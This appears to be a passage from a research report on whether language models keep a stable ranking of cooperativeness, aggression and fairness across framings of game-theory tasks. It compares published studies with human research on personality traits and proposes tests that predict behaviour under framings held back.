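| Later models, 10%, with a random player added in each phase | 84.4% | 87.3% | |
| Later models, 10%, three developers | 92.5% | 95.7% | 95.8% |

OpenAI's model cooperated more than Google's in all seven tournaments, but three of the gaps were only 2 to 3 points. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the models' opponents changed as the population evolved.

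The later models differed more consistently in how often they cooperated again after cooperating with an opponent who defected. In the four tournaments with a 10% or 25% chance of ending after each round, GPT-4o Mini did so between 16% and 47% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash between 2% and 11%. OpenAI's lead therefore doesn't come only from friendlier opponents.

The very large gap in the fifth row reflects a change in incentives. Against an opponent who cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good, a player who always cooperates can expect 30 points when each round has a 10% chance of being the last, 12 points at 25% and 4 points at 75%. A player who always defects can expect 14, 8 and about 5.3. Cooperating can therefore score more than defecting in the first two cases but not in the third. Gemini's cooperation rate fell sharply in line with this change, while GPT-4o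 Mini's rose, but their order stayed the same.

Affonso tested the same two later models with neutral letters and a fixed ten rounds. GPT-4o Mini again cooperated more than Gemini 2.5 Flash, by 50.3% to 28.5%, though both rates are far below those in most of the tournaments. This is a small piece of evidence that a pair of models can keep its order across two different versions of the repeated game.

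Payne and Alloui-Cros describe these patterns as "strategic fingerprints", with Gemini as ruthless and OpenAI as trusting. The description fits these models, but it soon went out of date as a description of their developers. In the neutral games, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated nine times as often as GPT-5 Mini.

Anthropic's profile changed as well. Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving of the three models, cooperating again 63% of the time after an opponent had exploited it. GPT-4o Mini had almost the same overall cooperation rate, but its forgiveness rate was 15 percentage points lower. In the neutral games, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall cooperation rate of any model but cooperated after only 4.5% of its opponents' defections. The Opus figure also includes rounds in which Claude had itself defected, but this difference in definition is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

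### Aggression

A model may defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma to avoid exploitation, so a low cooperation rate is not necessarily a sign of aggression. Chicken is a somewhat better test of aggression, because a player who refuses to give way risks the worst outcome for both sides.

In plain versions of Chicken, most models nearly always give way, so ranking those models by aggression would mean little. Affonso reports that 20 of the 25 models took the risky option less than 9% of the time in the neutral games. Most models also nearly always give way in GT-HarmBench's bare matrices. The models' order in Chicken was fairly stable between the stories and the matrices, but mainly because the few models that often refused to give way under one framing tended to do so under the other.

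Smaller models differ more from one another. Mammadli and colleagues found that IBM's Granite 4.1 8B refused to give way in 96% of its games, while the 3B and 30B models in the same series never refused. No one could have predicted this from the models' developer or size.

Aggression in Chicken also depends on what a model expects the other side to do. Cobben and colleagues added contracts and messages to their stories and tested six models. Both additions backfired in Chicken, because the models often pressed ahead once a contract or message indicated that the other party would give way. The share of games in which neither side gave way rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. These figures combine all six models, so they don't show whether the additions changed which models were most aggressive. But they do show that a model can look peaceful only because it is avoiding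 a collision. A ranking based on ordinary Chicken could therefore change when the prompt describes a weak or timid opponent.

The most direct evidence on whether the order changes comes from Zúñiga Bolívar, who had four models write aggressive strategies. Changing how the strategies were requested changed which model's strategies cooperated least. However, the models were following an instruction to be aggressive rather than choosing aggression themselves.

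None of these experiments lets a model decide whether to attack someone. Refusing to give way is at most a mild form of aggression, and the results provide little evidence about whether models would keep their order in a simulated war. A proper test would offer several levels of escalation, from a protest to an attack, and keep the consequences fixed while changing the story, the time pressure and the names of the options.

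### Fairness

The usual test of fairness is the ultimatum game, where the responder can refuse the proposer's offer. In Affonso's games, Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% of the money, close to the 40% average the paper cites for people. OpenAI's newest models offered less. This matches the order for cooperation, at least for the most and least cooperative models.

An ultimatum offer can be generous for selfish reasons, because the recipient may refuse a low one. The dictator game removes this motive because the recipient can't refuse. Affonso notes that people typically give away 20% to 30% in the dictator game and 40% to 50% in the ultimatum game, so fear of refusal may account for a large part of ultimatum offers. The study included a dictator game, but its conclusions about fairness rest on the ultimatum offers, which can't show whether the models with the highest offers have a stronger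 preference for an equal split or a stronger aversion to refusal.

The ultimatum offers also come only from prompts with neutral wording, so they don't show whether the order would hold if the money were an inheritance, a salary or a prize the proposer had won. The offers from Anthropic's models lie within 10 points of one another, so small differences in how those models respond to such a story could easily reorder them. Running the ultimatum and dictator games with the same models and stories would help explain why the order changed, if it did. If it changed only in the ultimatum game, the story probably affected the models' expectations about refusal. A change in the dictator game would suggest instead that the story affected how much they were willing to give.

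## What a stable ordering would show about a model

Suppose a study with enough models, framings and answers finds that the models keep their order. It is tempting to conclude that the top model has a more cooperative *disposition*, a lasting tendency to act cooperatively across a stated range of situations. That conclusion depends on a chain of claims:

1. The models kept their order under the framings tested.
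2. They would keep it under other framings too.
3. The differences come from the models, not from how the study collected or scored the answers.
4. What differs between the models is how willing they are to cooperate.
5. The more willing model will also cooperate more in real use.

How well an ordering generalizes to untested framings depends on how the tested ones were sampled. Han and colleagues' fifty prompts, for example, varied only in language and payoff size, so their ranking is no evidence of how the models would rank under new stories. Scoring errors are a separate problem because they can repeat across runs and produce a stable but wrong ranking. Kimi K2 would have ranked as treacherous in every rerun in which the parser recorded its empty replies as defections.

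The word "lasting" is easier to apply to a model than to a person, because a fixed version of a model does not age or learn from its last game. But the claim covers only that version, since OpenAI's and Google's small models swapped places in the ordering within a few generations.

The claim about willingness is the hardest to establish. Lin cites a strict standard from measurement theory: a score measures an attribute only if the attribute exists in the thing being tested and changes in it cause changes in the score. A stable order alone doesn't show that either condition holds. It shows that some lasting difference between the models affects their choices, but several differences other than willingness could have that effect.

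### Other reasons for a stable order

A stable ordering could reflect differences in comprehension. In the tournaments run by Payne and Alloui-Cros, GPT-4o Mini cooperated more than Gemini 2.5 Flash even when matches became too short for steady cooperation to be worthwhile. The order may have held only because Gemini followed the incentives and GPT-4o Mini didn't.

Asking a model about the payoffs under every framing catches the worst misreadings of the game. A stronger control is to add a version of each prompt in which cooperation is also the selfish choice, similar to GT-HarmBench's No Conflict games. For example, both players could get 5 points if both choose J and 0 if both choose F, while a player who chooses J alone gets 3 and the other gets 1. J earns a player more points whatever the other does, so a generous model and a selfish one should both choose it. A model that often chooses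 F here has probably misread the game, so its place in the original ranking is poor evidence of how cooperative it is.

A stable ordering could also arise because models recognise a famous game. Lin warns that items from well-known personality questionnaires appear word for word in models' training text, so a model's answers may come from memory. The Prisoner's Dilemma must also appear in that text, since many textbooks describe it and advise defecting. A model that recalls this advice would rank low in cooperativeness under every framing in which it recognises the game. Llama-3 8B may have recalled it, since it defected far more often when the prompt named the game.

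To test whether the order comes from models recognizing the games, researchers can include prompts with unfamiliar payoffs and stories, and ask each model in a separate conversation which game it was shown. If the order is the same for the prompts that the models identify and those they don't, recognition can't be producing it.

Models also differ in how much they reason before answering, and this can produce the same order under many framings. To test for this, researchers can run each model with reasoning switched on and off, where the developer allows it. For models that always reason, they can compare a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where careful thought leads a selfish player to defect, with a long repeated one, where it can favour cooperation. If the amount of reasoning explains the order, the models that reason most should rank near the bottom for cooperation in the one-shot game and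 near the top in the repeated one.

Experiments with people suggest that the two games measure different things. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand compared how much people gave away in a dictator game with how they played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which moves sometimes went wrong by accident. Generous people cooperated more, but only when the payoffs gave selfish players no reason to sustain cooperation.

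Finally, a model may tend towards one kind of answer. Lin cites an experiment in which models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts, and notes that training models to be agreeable can push their answers towards whatever sounds socially desirable. In a game, such a model would pick the kind-sounding option. Swapping letters and listing order removes the effect of a bias towards a symbol or position, but ruling out a bias towards kind words requires stories in which the kind-sounding option does harm. For example, "Share the file" could mean passing a partner's secret to a competitor.

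A model that prefers kind words will cooperate wherever the prompt describes cooperation kindly, which may cover most of what its users ask. That preference is still worth knowing about, but any claim about the model's disposition has to be limited to such prompts.

### Looking inside the model

Besides prompted answers, evidence could also come from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) use these to measure personality traits in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*. They prompt the model to show a trait strongly, to avoid it, and to respond neutrally, and average the activations in each condition. The difference between the strong and avoiding averages gives a direction, and they calculate how far along it the neutral average lies.

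A second model scores the text from the two extreme conditions. If those scores are 20 and 90 and the neutral activations lie 60% of the way from the low extreme to the high one, the trait score is 20 + 0.6 × 70 = 62. Ma and colleagues report that such scores change much less than questionnaire scores when the wording or role-play changes.

A steadier score is not necessarily more accurate. Both ends of the scale come from telling the model to behave a certain way, so the score still depends partly on how the model follows instructions. Ma and colleagues also measured broad personality traits rather than choices in games. Outsiders can't read the activations of closed models such as Claude or GPT, which are among the models buyers most want to compare.

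The method could still help with Lin's standard. If researchers pushed a model's activations along a "cooperative" direction and its cooperation rate rose under every framing, including the disguised ones, that would be evidence that the choices had a common cause.

### What the name of a game did to people

The debate over human traits began with a similar gap between evidence and conclusion. In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) summarise Walter Mischel's challenge that behaviour depends mainly on the specific situation rather than on stable traits. The correlation between trait and behaviour usually cited in this debate is about 0.3. Wang and colleagues' own experiments support a similar view of language models, whose personality scores varied more than people's did when the questions were repeated or reworded.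 But these experiments show how much each model's own scores vary, and models whose scores all vary can still keep their order on average.

A well-known experiment on framing seems to support Mischel. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, had Stanford students and Israeli pilots play a Prisoner's Dilemma over several rounds. Half of each group played under a name that suggested the stock market, and half under one that suggested a community. The students' residential assistants and the pilots' instructors, who knew the players, predicted who would cooperate in the first round.

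The community name raised first-round cooperation by about 30 to 40 percentage points, while the players' reputations did not predict who cooperated. The raters also underestimated the name's effect, changing their predictions by only 15 to 20 points when asked about the same players under the other name.

The experiment can't show whether the players would have kept their order, because each person played under only one name. It is therefore weaker evidence against traits than it looks. The order could have been perfectly stable despite the 40-point effect if the name changed everyone's cooperation by the same amount. The failed predictions show that acquaintances could not pick out the cooperators, but the acquaintances may have been poor judges.

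A low correlation may also result from measuring only a single choice. Suppose people's probabilities of cooperating average 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Even if a rater knew each person's exact probability, the ratings would correlate at only 0.4 with one yes-or-no decision, because most of the variation in single decisions is random. With the average of ten decisions, the correlation would be 0.81 (this report's calculation).

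### The reply from aggregation

Defenders of traits answered Mischel that a single act predicts little, and that researchers have to combine many acts from dissimilar situations before they can say how a person behaves in general. McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues (2018) restate this argument in *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?* *The Origins of Reputation* reports the same pattern in how people negotiate, with personality shaping their conduct when researchers measured that conduct across several negotiations rather than in one.

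If behaviour in any two situations correlates at 0.3, an average over five situations correlates at 0.68 with an average over five others, and an average over twenty correlates at 0.90 with an average over twenty others. This is why a single prompt from Han and colleagues ranked the models poorly, while a handful of varied prompts ranked them well.

A researcher can easily ask a language model the same question a thousand times in fresh conversations. This repetition averages out the chance variation in single answers, but it can't replace testing the model in dissimilar situations.

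### Whether the same people cooperate in different games

Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) made the best-known case for a general tendency to cooperate. As McAuliffe and colleagues describe the study, 576 people played one round each of a dictator game, both roles of a trust game, and a public goods game. They also played games in which they could punish others. People who cooperated more in one of the cooperation games tended to cooperate more in the others, while choices in the punishment games formed a separate cluster. Peysakhovich and colleagues called this general tendency a "cooperative phenotype", a stable willingness to give something up so that others benefit.

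*Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög, 2017) looked for the same pattern in more than 7,000 people in four countries. The table gives some of its correlations.

| Pair of games | Country | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator and public goods | United States | 0.31 |
| Dictator and public goods | Norway | 0.22 |
| Dictator and public goods | Austria | 0.13 |
| Dictator and public goods | Sweden | 0.12 |
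| Prisoner's Dilemma and public goods | Norway | 0.13 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma and dictator | Norway | 0.05 |

Reigstad and colleagues describe the American figure as similar to the one Peysakhovich and colleagues found. All the correlations are positive, but even with the highest, many people's rank would change from one game to the next. The Prisoner's Dilemma has the weakest correlations with the other games, perhaps because each person made only one choice between two options, while the other games let people choose an amount.

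Cooperation also lasted over time. Norwegians who had given nothing in either of two games cooperated about 30% of the time some four months later, against roughly 50% for those who had given part of their money in both. Reigstad and colleagues also computed a stability score for each person, 1 minus the change in average cooperation between the two dates, and about 71% of people scored above 0.67. This score measures what this report calls absolute stability, so two people who gave 45% and 55% and then swapped amounts would each score 0.9, even though their order had reversed.

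Positive correlations between games don't show what the games have in common. McAuliffe and colleagues point out that laboratory games share unusual features: the money is a windfall, the partner is anonymous, and the players will probably never meet again. The correlations might reflect only differences in how people respond to those features. To test this, they had 276 people play six rounds in each role of the dictator and trust games, extracted the part common to all their choices, and compared it with questionnaires filled in by the players and by people who knew them.

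The common part correlated moderately with both sets of reports of altruism, trust and trustworthiness, so it reflected more than the features of the laboratory. But when 200 of the players played again at least a week later, the common part no longer significantly predicted either set. McAuliffe and colleagues suggest that experience with such games changes what the games measure.

If one earlier session can affect people this way, the same concern applies to language models, which were trained on thousands of accounts of these games. Prompts about points and anonymous players also share features, as the laboratory games did, so a ranking that holds across them needs to be checked against a different kind of task, such as how often each model concedes a fair point while negotiating for a user.

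### Ranking characters inside one model

*Stick to your role!*, the study whose title comes closest to this subject, ranks the characters that a single model plays, not models. Kovač and colleagues used 60 characters from Tolkien's books and 50 real people. For each of ten personal values in a questionnaire, they correlated the characters' order after a conversation on one topic with their order after a conversation on another.

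The most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, reached an average correlation of 0.43 with the Tolkien characters and 0.50 with the real people when only the topic changed. Kovač and colleagues compared these figures with long-term studies of people, which found higher correlations even over periods of years, 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28.

Longer conversations weakened the order further. With Mixtral playing the Tolkien characters, the correlation fell from 0.42 after three messages to about 0.16 after 43. Each character's own ranking of the ten values stayed consistent, which suggests the characters were all drifting towards the same values, and Kovač and colleagues confirmed this in a further analysis.

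None of these figures shows whether one model consistently ranks above another. Suppose Model A gives a beggar 8 coins as Gandalf and 2 as Sauron after a conversation about chess, but 5 as Gandalf and 6 as Sauron after a joke. Model B's two characters give 4 coins and 1 coin both times. The order of the characters changes in A and stays the same in B, but A gives more on average than B on both occasions.

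The donation game in this example is adapted from one that Kovač and colleagues used, in which characters could give a beggar up to 10 coins. The order of the characters was even less stable in that game, with a correlation of at most 0.31. Characters who said they valued benevolence gave more, but the correlation stayed below 0.3 even in Mixtral, so a questionnaire about values is a poor substitute for observing choices.

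Their method could address this report's question if researchers dropped the characters, had each model hold the same conversations about chess, jokes or grammar, and then ranked the models by how much they gave. Long conversations would be worth including, because the drift suggests that the effect of an opening instruction may fade.

### Three objections to the standard

A stable order doesn't show how often models cooperate or how much they differ, so a report of one should always give the rates as well. Three models that cooperate 4%, 3% and 2% of the time under every framing keep their order perfectly, but all three nearly always defect. The order is still an accurate comparison, but it matters little to anyone choosing between these models, since neighbouring models differ in one decision per hundred. Telling 4% from 3% with confidence would also take about 2,700 answers per model (this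 report's calculation).

Others would say that the standard is too strict. A model's behavior can be completely regular even if its rank changes with the framing, like that of the child at Mischel and Shoda's summer camp who was aggressive after an adult's warning but not after another child's friendly approach. A model that cooperates more when told to be selfish, as Qwen3 and Grok did, may rank near the top under that instruction and near the bottom under the opposite one, and anyone who knows this pattern can predict both ranks.

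If the order changes with the framing, no single general scale of cooperativeness fits those models and framings, but the models may still have narrower dispositions tied to particular types of framing. A researcher can test for these by subtracting the models' average under each framing from each model's score, as Mischel and Shoda did with the children, and then checking whether each model's pattern of differences recurs in new prompts of the same types. If it does, describing how the model responds under each condition is more useful than giving it a rank.

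The remaining objection is that a model's rank depends on which other models are included. Adding a new model can move an existing one from second place to third without any change in that model's behaviour. Comparisons between pairs are unaffected, since adding a model can't change which of two existing models cooperates more.

A summary figure such as Spearman's rho depends more on which models are included than the result for a single pair does. If four models completely reverse their order between two framings, rho is -1. If four much less cooperative models are added, and these also reverse their order but stay below the first four in both framings, rho for all eight is 0.52, although none of the original pairs has become more stable. Researchers should therefore publish the result for each pair, and use a fixed set of models when comparing correlations across studies.

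### Predicting the order under framings held back

The most direct test of a claimed disposition is whether it predicts new results. The test also needs a rival prediction for comparison, because a ranking of models is of little use if knowing each model's developer would predict the results just as well.

1. Sort the framings by kind, such as labels, stories and languages, and hold back one whole kind. If near-copies of a prompt appear on both sides, prediction is too easy.
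2. Rank the models by their average cooperation rate under the remaining framings, and write down which model in each pair should cooperate more under the framings held back.
3. Write down a second prediction that ignores the two models' own scores. For models from different developers, compare the averages of each developer's other models. For two models from the same developer, guess from size.
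4. Run the framings held back, and score both predictions on the pairs that differ by more than two standard errors.
5. Repeat the procedure with each kind of framing held back in turn.

GT-HarmBench allows a rough test in which the stories are the known framing and the bare payoff matrix is the held-out one. The figures that follow are this report's calculations. The guess requires at least two models from each developer, and Llama 3.2 3B is excluded because it failed the check on whether it read the payoffs. That leaves nine models: two from Anthropic, five from OpenAI and two from Alibaba.

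In Chicken, the game with the most stable order, 21 of the 36 pairs of models had clearly different scores when shown only the payoff matrix. The models' scores in the story versions correctly predicted which model would score higher in all 21 pairs. Guessing from developer and size, assuming the larger model in a family gives way more, was also correct for all 21. The stable order in Chicken has therefore not been shown to contain any information about individual models beyond their developer and size.

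In the Stag Hunt, the guess based on the scores of each developer's other models did better than the ranking based on the models' own scores. Among the 21 clear pairs of models from different developers, the guess was right for 18 and the ranking for 12, with one tie. Part of that difference was luck, because the two Qwen models swapped places and each one's story score happened to predict the other's position well. Two-thirds of the pairs also included one of Anthropic's two models, which scored far higher than the rest under the bare matrix.

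A ranking that predicts no better than the guess may still reflect a real disposition, since a developer's training could make all its models more cooperative. The comparison shows whether testing the individual model was worthwhile. Pairs of models are most informative when the two predictions disagree about them, but in Chicken the predictions disagreed on none of the clear pairs. A study designed for this test would include several models of similar size from each developer.

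### When a buyer needs the rates themselves

A company that has already decided to use a model to negotiate with suppliers can use a ranking to choose which one. The ranking must hold for prompts like the company's own, and the gaps between models must be large enough to outweigh differences in price or speed.

Someone deciding whether to use any model at all needs absolute rates, as does a regulator setting a limit or an evaluator who has to state how often a system will attack or break an agreement. Knowing that the order is stable isn't enough for them, because a change in framing may push nearly every model over the limit at once, as removing the stories did in GT-HarmBench's Prisoner's Dilemma.

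It takes many trials to show that a model almost never defects. If a model defects in none of *n* independent trials, its true defection rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 trials without a defection, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000. These limits apply only to the framing tested, so an evaluator has to repeat the trials for each kind of prompt the model will receive and judge the model by its worst result.
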